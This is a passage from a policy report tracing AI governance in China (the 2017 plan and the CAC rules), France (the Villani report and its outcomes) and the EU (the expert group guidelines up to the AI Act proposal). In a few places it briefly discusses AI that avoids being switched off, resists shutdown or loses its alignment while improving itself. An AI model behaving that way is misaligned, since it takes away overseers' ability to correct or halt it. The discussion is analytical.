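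Ding observed that the government gave no further specifics on its legal and safety targets, and Creemers compared the whole plan to a list of wishes for Santa. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave industry much more precise instructions. Its three-year action plan of December 2017, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) reproduces, set numerical targets for individual products, such as facial recognition that could identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes by 2020. Section V gave safety officials no comparable target.

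### What "robot alienation" might mean

One phrase in section V may refer to machines that turn against people. The State Council says China will study major problems shared by all countries, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The Chinese for "robot alienation" is *jiqiren yihua* (机器人异化), where *jiqiren* is the ordinary word for a robot. *Yihua* combines characters meaning "different" and "transform", and Chinese writers typically use it for Marx's theory of alienation, in which workers lose control over their labour and its products come to dominate them.

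The commenter on LessWrong guessed that the drafters meant robots that develop alien or unaligned values, but was not sure. The commenter found few uses of the phrase outside the plan, and a friend thought it referred to people losing their jobs to robots.

Chinese scholarship gives the second guess some support. The philosopher Xiao Feng (肖峰), writing about what the view of machines in Marx's *Capital* implies for AI, uses *yihua* for the alienated labour that, along with unemployment, results from the capitalist use of machines. Xiao looks for the solution in social institutions rather than in the machines. But Xiao writes of "labour alienation", whereas in the plan the robot becomes alienated.

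The position of the phrase also counts against the jobs reading. The State Council mentions unemployment explicitly elsewhere and deals with it under training, while "robot alienation" comes directly before safety supervision. The more alarming reading also fits Marx's theory, because a robot that escapes its makers' purposes is a human product that has become a hostile power. On balance, the phrase more likely refers to something going wrong with robots than to job losses, but this reading is uncertain because the phrase is only five characters long.

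Even on that reading, it commits the government to very little. The State Council proposes international research but sets no budget or deadline and places no duty on developers. Creemers warns that the drafters included several phrases to placate parts of the bureaucracy, and this could easily be one of them.

The general idea was available in China. Ding describes a November 2017 book in which researchers at Tencent and a government think tank discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of safety and ethics principles from a conference in California that January. The researchers called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Still, only one of the conference's more than 150 participants worked at a Chinese institution. In *Research on the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能风险研究, 2020), Wang Yanyu (王彦雨), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treated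 strong AI as a major future risk and argued that ethical constraints and company self-governance would probably fail to contain it. Wang described the study of AI risk as a field that still urgently needed opening up.

### Principles and norms from the science ministry

Two documents on ethics follow most clearly from the plan. The State Council had put the office responsible for carrying out the plan in the Ministry of Science and Technology. Creemers and colleagues thought the ministry was losing influence and had pushed for the plan partly to stay relevant. In 2019 the office set up an expert committee on AI governance.

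That June, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) published its *Governance Principles for New Generation AI* (2019). Its eight principles include fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. The committee asks everyone involved in AI to avoid mistaken use and prohibit abuse and malicious use, so the principles cover both careless organisations and people who want to do harm.

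It also has a principle called "safe and controllable", again using *anquan*. The principle concerns AI systems themselves, which should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and better at withstanding interference. Under agile governance, the committee calls for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI. This is more directly about how the technology behaves than anything in the plan's list of dangers.

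The committee followed this in September 2021 with its *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* (新一代人工智能伦理规范), which it said would carry out the 2017 plan and refine the 2019 principles. The norms set six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The committee responds mainly to worries about prejudice, discrimination and leaks of personal information, which are mostly institutional failures. But it also wants people to be able to halt an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control.

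Both documents offer ethical guidance and have no penalties of their own, so neither forced companies to do anything. The science ministry's approach gained more political backing in March 2022, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on ethics in science and technology. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces these opinions to a draft by the ministry. The opinions call for scientists and developers to set up internal ethics procedures, and they list AI as one of three areas of particular concern.

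### Binding rules from the internet regulator

The rules with legal force came from a different part of the state, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC was founded in 2014, and its main job is to regulate online content. It drafted three sets of rules on algorithms and AI, which other ministries then signed.

| Rules | In force from | Main duties of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Intervene by hand in lists of trending topics; let users turn recommendations off; explain decisions that greatly affect a user; avoid unreasonable price discrimination; protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules algorithms set |
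| Synthetic media, or "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Watermark generated content and label it clearly if it could mislead; register users under their real names; review prompts and outputs; remind users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful sources of training data; take measures against discrimination and inaccuracy; uphold "core socialist values"; stop illegal output, correct the model and report the incident |

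All three require some firms to assess their own *anquan* risks and file information in a national algorithm registry.

#### Recommendation algorithms

The first set of rules had its origins before the 2017 plan. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) starts with a December 2016 interview with Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance. Zhang said that Toutiao, the company's popular news app, did not need an editor-in-chief and would not try to teach its users any values. That month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

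According to Sheehan, the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a particular story, but ByteDance had handed that decision to Toutiao's algorithm, which followed each reader's interests. The party feared losing control of the news agenda. The algorithm itself was doing what its makers wanted, so this report classes the danger as coming from how a company ran its product.

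The rules also deal with harms that have little to do with propaganda. In 2020 a widely read magazine article described how delivery algorithms pushed food couriers to take dangerous risks to meet deadlines. Public anger led officials to add the protections for workers within a year. The 2017 plan had a similar concern with employment, but Sheehan traces the protections to journalists and labour sociologists rather than to the plan. The final text of the rules does not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

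#### Synthetic media

Human intent is much more prominent in the rules on synthetic media. In February 2019 an internet user started a national argument about deepfakes by posting a clip from a television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. That November the CAC issued a first set of rules that banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news and required labels on false audio and video. The later rules extended this to most generated text, images and sound. Sheehan found that Tencent had promoted the blander name "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes".

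The CAC wanted to protect the state as well as people whose faces might be used without their consent. Providers must keep to "the correct political direction", and they need a security assessment if a tool could produce content that affects the nation's image. Under these rules, someone who makes a satirical video of an official could count as misusing the technology, as could a fraudster who imitates the voice of a victim's relative.

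#### Generative AI

The CAC finished the synthetic media rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules already covered generated text, but labels do little about confident falsehoods when users already know they are talking to a chatbot. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required providers to ensure that their training data and their models' output were "true and accurate". Sheehan pointed out that nobody knew how to do this with large language models, which sometimes generate false statements.

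In the draft, part of the danger came from the technology's own behaviour, since a model can produce a falsehood that neither its developer nor its user wants. Such errors are ordinary unreliability, though, and very different from a system resisting correction. The draft also addressed deliberate misuse and kept the older demands about political content.

After a public debate among scholars and companies, the government published the final Interim Measures in July, as The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023) reported. They were much less strict than the draft. Providers had to take effective measures to improve accuracy instead of guaranteeing it, and systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China were exempt. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is what the public reads, but it would leave a large gap if the worry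 were loss of control, because a laboratory could train and run a very capable model internally outside the measures.

#### How much the plan contributed

The three sets of rules grew mostly out of older internet controls. The CAC chose the subjects and wrote the drafts, and the science ministry did not sign either of the first two sets. The plan set a goal of having AI regulations by 2025, but the campaign against Toutiao had begun seven months before the plan appeared, and that campaign would probably have led to rules without the plan.

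There are some signs of a connection between the plan and the later rules. The science ministry signed a 2021 set of guiding opinions on governing algorithms, and it joined the CAC in issuing the Interim Measures. The registry also resembles the traceability that section V of the plan called for, since firms must disclose how they train and deploy an algorithm. It may have given officials only limited insight at first. Companies described early meetings in which CAC staff understood so little of the technical detail that the firms' representatives had to use metaphors.

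### Who or what had to be controllable

On one reading, "controllable" meant that the state should control companies and what they publish. The binding rules strongly support this reading. Sheehan identifies control of information as their overriding goal, and the registry's threshold is based on political influence, since it applies to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The registry might therefore exclude a dangerous chemistry model with few users, even though it would cover a list of trending celebrity gossip.

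The other reading is that the technology itself should behave predictably and remain under human control. The wording is hard to dismiss as a euphemism for censorship, because censorship gives little reason to test a robot's reliability, and the expert committee's demand that people be able to halt an AI system would apply equally to a factory machine. President Xi Jinping repeated the plan's formula in a 2018 speech, saying China must ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, but he left the details to others.

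The word probably carried both meanings, and the state put far more legal force behind the first. The two overlap in practice, because a company can't keep a chatbot within political limits without steering its output. Censorship therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to work on controlling their models. Developers would not necessarily learn from that work whether an autonomous system would accept being shut down. Chinese safety frameworks began to address that problem by name only after these rules were in place.

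## France's Villani report and its results, 2018–2022

In September 2017 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked the mathematician Cédric Villani to draw up proposals for an AI strategy. Villani held a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and had just entered parliament for President Emmanuel Macron's party. He presented his report in Paris on 29 March 2018, and Macron closed the same event by announcing a national strategy. A week later Villani explained the work to members of both chambers, at a hearing recorded in *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) of OPECST, the French parliament's office for evaluating science and technology. He said the mission had grown from four months to six, which let his team work fairly closely with the government before the launch.

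### Opaque algorithms and foreign suppliers

*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) located the danger mainly in algorithms that nobody can explain and in France's dependence on American and Chinese technology companies.

Villani worried that machine learning made decisions hard to explain. In an older kind of program, someone writes the rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone who earns less than a certain amount, so the bank can tell a rejected applicant which rule applied. A deep neural network instead learns hundreds of thousands or even millions of numerical parameters, and it is almost impossible to trace how they produced a particular decision. Villani thought this mattered fairly little when a network sorts photographs, but he argued that a society could not accept unexplained decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health.

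Opacity also hides discrimination. French law already prohibited rules that look neutral but disadvantage some groups without good reason, so France mostly lacked a way to detect the offence. Villani's examples were largely American, including research which found that Google's targeted advertising was more likely to offer women lower-paid jobs. He thought such systems only reproduce prejudice already in their data, but a model can also treat a group unfairly just because the group is small, as in the White House's false-names example.

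Villani wrote that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects, a term he took from a 2013 parliamentary report. As examples of this dependence, he cited an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. A handful of companies held most of the useful data and used it to strengthen their position. Villani expected the countries that led in AI to control the systems other countries relied on, which would make those countries less independent.

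Macron made a similar point to Wired, warning that American companies would make "private choices that deal with collective values", as EUobserver reported. A company can cause this harm without wanting to and without making a mistake. Dependence therefore fits best under what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure, though it is also an institutional failure when a ministry buys a foreign system without thinking about the consequences.

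### What Villani meant by control

The report's section "How Do We Stay in Control?" covers predictive policing and autonomous weapons. By control, Villani meant that a person inside an institution makes the decision and answers for it. The French data protection authority (CNIL) had used the idea in much the same way in *How can humans keep the upper hand?*, its ethics report of December 2017. That report came out of 45 debates and events with around 3,000 participants and contributed to Villani's mission, according to CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence*.

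Police in several American cities were using software to predict where crimes would happen, or who would commit them or be victims, while French police were still considering it. Villani, like the White House, cited ProPublica's investigation, adding that the risk score wrongly marked black prisoners as likely reoffenders far more often than white ones.

Villani also worried about how such scores affect the judges who receive them. A judge may have to defend a decision to free a prisoner rated as dangerous, but not a decision to follow the software. Judges could keep the formal power to decide but gradually stop using it. Villani did see one advantage in the software. It doesn't tire, whereas judges sometimes free fewer prisoners at the end of the day than in the morning.

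French law had prohibited court decisions based solely on automated profiling since 1978. Villani wanted citizens to know about their rights to an explanation and an appeal. He also wanted a procedure, fixed in advance, that always makes a person responsible, whether the one who made the decision or the creator of the algorithm. And he asked whether some decisions should be left entirely to people, even though people make mistakes.

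Villani told parliament that everyone agreed on banning killer robots but nobody knew how to define them precisely. A broad definition would cover anti-missile systems that armies already use, and a narrow one would cover nothing. He proposed a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, and thought it would be a long time before a weapon could adapt to any situation as a person can. In the meantime, he thought France should lead the work on international rules "without having to forego advanced capabilities". This position suits France but gives other countries little reason to hold back first.

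The report gives less attention to danger from human intent. Villani noted that private companies now develop the components of AI weapons for civilian purposes, so anyone with some training in AI could misuse them. He suggested an observatory to monitor the spread of such weapons. At the hearing he also mentioned deliberate manipulation, citing Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of using targeted messages to influence voters.

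Villani gave almost no space to systems that act against their makers' intentions. In the report, he set aside AI's "existential threats" as "purely speculative considerations" and observed that public debate centred on everyday algorithms. He was more explicit in parliament, where he said that the danger, now and for a long time to come, was not that AI would become autonomous. He said technology might still end up dictating what people do, but only because people often put themselves in chains through lack of thought.

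### The remedies

Villani's most detailed proposal was for a body of certified public experts who could audit algorithms at the request of a court, an independent regulator or the Defender of Rights (the French ombudsman). Certification mattered because courts often would not accept outside observations of an algorithm's behaviour as proof.

The auditors could sometimes test an algorithm without reading its source code. To check whether a recruitment website treats men and women equally, they could submit a very large number of invented CVs for men and women with the same career paths, then compare the interviews and salaries offered to each group. The state might force the website to open an interface for tests on this scale. This method partly avoids the problem of trade secrets, but it finds only the kinds of discrimination auditors think to test for. Villani also wanted support for journalists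 and associations that do similar work, since few in France had technical staff like ProPublica's.

Audits would mostly happen after a complaint. To catch problems earlier, Villani proposed a discrimination impact assessment modeled on the privacy assessment in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that was about to take effect. The GDPR requires companies to study the likely effects of some kinds of data processing on people's rights, correct the problems they find and keep evidence for inspectors. Villani's proposal would have required developers to do the same for discrimination, with free software to help the less experienced. In France this would be harder for race than for sex, because French law tightly restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin.

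Villani argued for collective rights over data because data protection law covers only individuals. If a police force or a delivery company uses statistics to decide which districts get more patrols or couriers, the decision can harm everyone in a district without using any identifiable person's data. Villani described this gap much more clearly than the right that would fill it. His one concrete measure was to let victims win compensation through class actions over personal data. At the time, an association could only get a court to stop the infringement, so victims would go through a long and costly case and receive nothing.

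Villani also asked for ethics training in all engineering and computer science courses, and for public funding of research on explaining AI decisions. He wanted a national ethics committee for digital technology, similar to the one that had advised on health and the life sciences since 1983. Ministers, the presidents of the parliamentary chambers and universities would be able to ask for its opinion, and it could also choose its own subjects. Villani wanted ordinary citizens to help set its agenda. Its opinions would cover the state's choices, such as the use of AI for surveillance, and it would consider long-term prospects as well as immediate industrial ones.

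### Where the money went

Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022 to reverse a brain drain and catch up with American and Chinese companies, as Pakistan Today's *France to spend $1.8 billion on AI to compete with US, China* (2018) reported. Villani had deliberately left costs out of his report, but he told parliament that an earlier government report had proposed the same sum over about ten years.

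*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, is the fullest account of what followed. The court found that the state had committed just under €1.3 billion, though poor records make this figure approximate. Spending on research rose from a planned €445 million to €588 million. Defence and security received €366 million, a little less than planned. Support for AI in the economy fell from a planned €390 million to €114 million, and higher education below doctoral level received none of its planned €128 million. Ethics, one of the four priorities Macron had announced, had no budget line of its own.

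The research money funded four interdisciplinary institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. An international jury chose them in April 2019, and together they have 150 research chairs. Villani had proposed a network like this and a public supercomputer, which France opened in 2019 and named Jean Zay. By June 2022 Jean Zay could perform 37 million billion calculations per second, up from 16 million billion. The American supercomputer Summit had already reached 200 million billion when Jean Zay opened.

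Most of this spending responded to the danger of dependence, with mixed results. French researchers helped lead BigScience, an international project whose language model Bloom performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. But nobody brought together the companies and money that might have turned it into a product like ChatGPT. The Health Data Hub, a platform for research on French patients' records, cost the state about €80 million and ran on an American company's cloud. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found that it could not fully rule out American intelligence services requesting the data. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but missed the deadline. The intelligence service that Villani had mentioned renewed its contract with Palantir in 2019.

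### What happened to the safeguards

Macron initially seemed to support strong rules on transparency. EPIC's *French President* (2018) reported his promise that algorithms used by the state, and by companies that receive public funding, would be open. His commitment on other private firms was weaker. Bloomberg's *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (2018) quoted him telling Wired that "we will increase the collective pressure". The promise about the state already had an exception, because a law of 8 March 2018 allowed universities to withhold the algorithms they used to help rank applicants.

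| Villani's proposal | Position by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Certified experts to audit algorithms | No such body; a state unit, PEReN, analysed online platforms for regulators |
| Discrimination impact assessment | No legal duty |
| Collective rights over data | No new right |
| Compensation through class actions | Available for data protection breaches under a law of June 2018 |
| Ethics training for engineers | Not a priority of the strategy |
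| Research on explainable AI | Some support, mainly through an industrial programme on trustworthy AI |
| Digital ethics committee | A pilot committee, from December 2019 |
| Observatory for autonomous weapons | Apparently none; the defence ministry had its own ethics committee |

PEReN, which the government created in 2020, was the closest thing to Villani's audit body. Its data scientists study how digital platforms work so that regulators can adapt or enforce the rules, and the public research institute Inria supported it through a pilot project called RegalIA. This gave the state technical skills it had largely lacked. But because PEReN was built to help regulators with platforms, a woman who suspected a bank's credit model of discrimination could not ask it for certified evidence, and police and court software was outside its main remit.

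The class action reform can't really be credited to the report, because the bill was already before parliament when Villani published. The same law led to France's firmest rule on black boxes. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and validation. Officials must also be able to explain in detail how the system reached its result. The ruling is very close to Villani's principle, but it covers only public bodies, and an agency can avoid the ban by having an official make the final decision. That official may then defer to the software, as Villani feared judges would.

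Villani had wanted the ethics committee to be a separate institution with a legal basis. In April 2018 he told parliament that the choice between an independent committee and a new chamber of the existing bioethics committee was still open. The government settled on a smaller body, a pilot under the bioethics committee, and made it permanent only in 2024.

#### The defence ministry

The defence ministry went furthest towards making Villani's idea of control an official position. It ran its part of the strategy separately and spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects. The largest, ARTEMIS.IA, was a French-built system for analysing large volumes of military data. The armed forces' intelligence staff began using it in 2023.

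In January 2020 the ministry set up a defence ethics committee. In its April 2021 opinion on lethal weapons, the committee said France should renounce fully autonomous weapons, but that the armed forces could, under conditions, develop weapons with some autonomous functions that remain under human command. The opinion followed Villani in treating autonomy as a matter of degree, which again let France support limits while continuing to develop most of what it wanted. The opinion was only advisory, and the ministry both hosted the committee and bought the weapons.

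### Why so few of the safeguards survived

The government never legislated for the audits, the discrimination assessments or the collective rights. It doesn't seem to have publicly rejected them either, so any explanation has to be partly a guess.

The type of remedy probably mattered a lot. The Cour des comptes found that the government had relied almost entirely on spending, mostly from existing funds, because it wanted to make announcements and get started quickly. Existing funds can pay for a research chair within a couple of years, but requiring every developer to assess discrimination means passing a law, appointing an inspector and dealing with objections from industry.

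Villani himself may have reduced the pressure for stronger rules. He told parliament that research was the most urgent matter and that the GDPR was "au bon niveau de protection" (at the right level of protection), so long as it did not hold companies back. This is hard to reconcile with his report, published the week before, which had described "blind spots" in the same law. In his summary of the ethics chapter, he mentioned the ethics committee but not the audits, the discrimination assessments or the class actions.

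Nobody in government had much capacity to push for the report's proposals. Villani had asked for a coordinator across ministries, with a centre of around 30 specialists. As OPECST noted at a later hearing, Bertrand Pailhès took the coordinator's job but left in November 2019. The post moved to the economy ministry in March 2020, and the new coordinator had little staff beyond a deputy. Ethics training disappeared along with the rest of the higher education budget. By then the European Commission was preparing its own AI rules, which gave French ministers a fair reason to wait.

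In 2025 the auditors judged that about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely unfulfilled. The government funded much of what he had proposed against dependence but adopted only a little of what he had proposed against opaque and unfair decisions. Although Villani had located danger in institutions, the French state accepted few new constraints on its own institutions.

### Did Villani close a question too early?

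Villani had good reasons for his priorities. Biased scores and badly designed public algorithms were already hurting people, and investigators could document the harm. He told parliament about American schools that had used an algorithm to evaluate teachers and dismissed some good ones because of its unstable results. France could also prevent such cases, since it ran its own courts, police and schools. Villani expected that if the state did nothing, the public would distrust AI and lose many of its benefits.

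He also saw talk of all-powerful AI as part of the dependence problem. He noted that some of the most prominent people in the industry promoted the "myth of Singularity", the idea that machines will rapidly outgrow human intelligence, and that Silicon Valley still set the terms of debate. If a French government based its policy on such predictions, it would be adopting a foreign industry's account of the technology. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a prediction's origin is weak evidence about whether it is true.

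The main objection to Villani is that he treated the question of whether autonomous AI was dangerous as settled, not that he ranked present harms first, which American and British officials did too. He told parliament that every expert in Europe working on these subjects shared his view that autonomous AI was not the danger, and would continue to share it for a long time. That was wrong, or at least much too strong. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published in November 2017 by researchers at DeepMind in London, introduced a set of simple test environments, one of which checks whether an agent learns to avoid being switched off. The researchers did not claim that disaster was near, but they clearly thought the problem was real enough to study.

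Villani could have kept the question open with little effort. Even the Obama administration, which also played down superintelligence, had recommended monitoring AI milestones and researching containment. Villani proposed neither. His research on explanation could have helped, since people can correct a system more easily when they understand it, but he designed it for loan applicants and defendants. Someone worried about loss of control would also want to know whether a system accepts correction, and they could learn little about that from an explanation of one credit decision.

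Whether the omission did France much harm before 2023 is less clear. The Cour des comptes found that officials had failed to anticipate generative AI and so had to reallocate money after ChatGPT appeared. But they had mainly missed a commercial and scientific change, and nobody lost control of the chatbots of 2022. A research programme on the subject would also have had few capable systems to test in 2018, although DeepMind's experiments needed only very simple ones.

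The new ethics committee was well placed to reopen the question, since Villani wanted it to look at the long term, but the government asked it to begin with chatbots, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. OPECST later acknowledged that generative AI required France to adapt the 2018 strategy. The government gave that task to a new commission, which reported in 2024.

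## The European Union's route to the AI Act proposal, 2018–2021

The European rules that French ministers were waiting for grew out of an investment plan. The European Commission, the EU's executive and normally the only body that can propose EU laws, set out its first general policy on AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (April 2018), which is mostly about money and skills. Private investors had put about €2.4–3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, against €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted total investment, public and private, to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Like Villani, it feared that Europe would end up using systems developed elsewhere.

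The Commission named most of the dangers in a single sentence: safety and liability, criminal use or attacks, and bias and discrimination. These combine institutional failure with human intent. The Commission came closest to locating danger in autonomous systems when it wrote that advanced robots and connected products might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they entered operation. But it treated this as a reason to check whether existing safety and liability rules still worked. It noted that EU safety law already covered the intended use and foreseeable misuse of products. Both concepts are central to the AI Act proposal, so the Commission was thinking in terms of product safety before its AI experts had met.

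The European Parliament had been more alarmed, writing in a 2017 resolution on robotics that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Renda (2019) complained that fear had tainted the European debate and noted that Parliament's report evoked Frankenstein on its opening page. Renda also belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people the Commission brought together in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations.

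### The expert group's draft and final text

The group published the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) in December. It asked that AI have an ethical purpose and be technically robust, because people with good intentions can still cause harm if they have not mastered the technology. That mostly describes institutional failure. But the draft also has a list of "critical concerns":

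- identification of people without their consent;
- covert AI, where people do not know they are dealing with a machine;
- mass scoring of citizens;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- "potential longer-term concerns".

A notice above the list admitted that members disagreed about how worrying these were, and another described the longer-term concerns as highly controversial.

The group gave three examples of these longer-term concerns. The first was artificial consciousness, which might allow machines to suffer (a harm to AI systems, which fits none of the three locations). The second was artificial moral agents, systems that form their own judgements about right and wrong and act on them. The third was general AI that improves itself without supervision, a prospect the White House had discussed in 2016. In a footnote, the group added that nothing guarantees such a system's goals will survive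 each redesign, so it might lose its alignment with human values even if its makers had built them in carefully. The group accepted that the probability might be very low, but thought the possible harm high enough to justify spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. In the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, the group moved the critical concerns from the chapter on principles to examples at the end. It kept a short paragraph on the long term but moved general AI, consciousness and moral agents to a footnote, with a note that many people consider them unrealistic. It dropped the explanations of how each might cause harm, and asked for regular assessments where the draft had asked for investment. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the long-term section had disappeared completely.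 That is an overstatement, but the remaining text did not explain how people might lose control of a system.

According to the same article, the group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and covert AI. Metzinger said that industry representatives then pushed the group to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document. The December draft already used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so at least some of this softening happened before the public consultation.

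Metzinger's complaint that no non-negotiable principles remained is slightly too strong. The final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and it states that developers should not proceed with a system if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But it leaves that judgment to the developers themselves, whereas a red line names the forbidden use, so outsiders can see who has crossed it.

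### Metzinger's criticism and the defence

Within days, Metzinger publicly called the guidelines, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best document in the world on the subject. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* are harsher, describing the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He considered "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy and an unethical company with robust AI would behave unethically more effectively. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment.

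Metzinger also accused industry of "ethics washing", or prolonging an ethical debate to delay binding law. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats, by Klöver and Fanta's count, while the group had only four experts in ethics. Still, he told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe's basic idea was right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could be its selling point against American and Chinese competitors.

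The fullest defence came from the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Smuha pointed out that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that no member used the right to write a dissenting opinion. But according to the document's first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it, which weakens this evidence of agreement. In the final text, "trustworthy" applies to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the machine. That answers the conceptual complaint fairly well, but a voluntary document can do little about a deliberately unethical company.

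Smuha's better argument is that disagreements over the most controversial points, including general AI, often did not divide industry from everyone else. Klöver and Fanta inadvertently support this. They reported that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi (2019), in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, praised the finished guidelines as a clear benchmark, and disclosed that Google Europe, another member of the group, had funded some of his research. Renda, too, saw no sign that AI was moving towards general intelligence in the immediate future. On the other side, the group included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Industry pressure therefore seems to explain the loss of the red lines well, but the cuts to the long-term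 section poorly.

One practical argument for those cuts was that the group was writing for developers and users of AI, who could do almost nothing about self-improving general AI in 2019. But most of them could do nothing about lethal weapons either, and the group kept a full passage on those. The members who called the scenarios unrealistic also left the draft's main argument largely unanswered, since the draft had already conceded that the probability of the scenarios might be very low.

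Smuha replied to the charge of ethics washing that the Commission had ordered non-binding guidelines, so critics should not blame the group for writing them. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group went further and asked the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns and to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

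### The White Paper of February 2020

Before taking office as president of the European Commission in December 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In that time the Commission instead published a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Its opening list of risks, which AI Standards Hub's *White paper on artificial intelligence* reproduces, consists of opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private lives and criminal use. The law firm CMS's *High-risk AI* emphasises that the Commission also wanted to stop national rules from fragmenting the European market.

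The Commission's main idea was to regulate only high-risk AI. A system would qualify if it belonged to a sector where serious risks were likely, such as health or transport, and its particular use was also risky. A fault in a hospital's appointment system, for example, would not normally justify new legislation, even though health is a sensitive sector. Recruitment, however, would count as high-risk in any sector. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already suggested a similar approach, with five levels of regulation ranging from none at all to a complete ban.

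A leaked draft of the White Paper had suggested a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places, but the Commission left it out of the final version. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, both members of the group, called the White Paper disappointing in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* and asked whether the group's ethicists had only been a fig leaf.

### How the 2021 proposal sorts AI systems

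The Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal starts from a system's **intended purpose**, the use that the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Similar face-matching software could unlock a phone or search a crowd for a suspect, and the Commission wanted the law to treat these uses very differently. The Commission dropped the sector-based test and sorted uses into four classes.

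| Class | Main examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful subliminal manipulation; harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups; social scoring by public authorities; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | A ban |
| High-risk | Safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices; listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, borders and courts | Detailed requirements, and an assessment before sale |
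| Transparency-only | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | A duty to tell people |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No new duties; voluntary codes |

The proposal addressed several of the concerns that Metzinger had wanted to make red lines. It banned citizen scoring and public identification, although police could still use live facial recognition to look for missing children, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes. On covert AI, it imposed a duty to inform people. It did not cover weapons, because the Commission excluded systems for exclusively military use, and it omitted the longer-term concerns. Metzinger had warned that companies used ethics debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, as Times Higher Education reported. Companies may have gained some time, but they did not prevent a bill.

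In most of these classes, the danger comes from an organisation that builds a poor system or uses one carelessly. The Commission was unusually free to describe such failures because it runs no police forces, courts or benefit offices, so few of the failures would be its own.

### A hiring tool, from design to sale

Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants by their CVs and advertises it as a way to draw up shortlists. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company would have to do the following before selling it:

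1. **Manage the risks.** It identifies what could go wrong in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the scores to decide whom to dismiss, and then reduces those risks.
2. **Check the data.** If most of the past employees in the training data were men, it looks for the resulting bias and corrects it. It could process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary for this purpose. That would have eased the problem that French restrictions created for Villani's discrimination assessment.
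3. **Document the system.** It writes a technical file, makes the software keep logs, and tells employers how accurate the rankings are and for which groups they are less reliable.
4. **Make oversight possible.** A recruiter must be able to override a ranking, stop the system and stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much.
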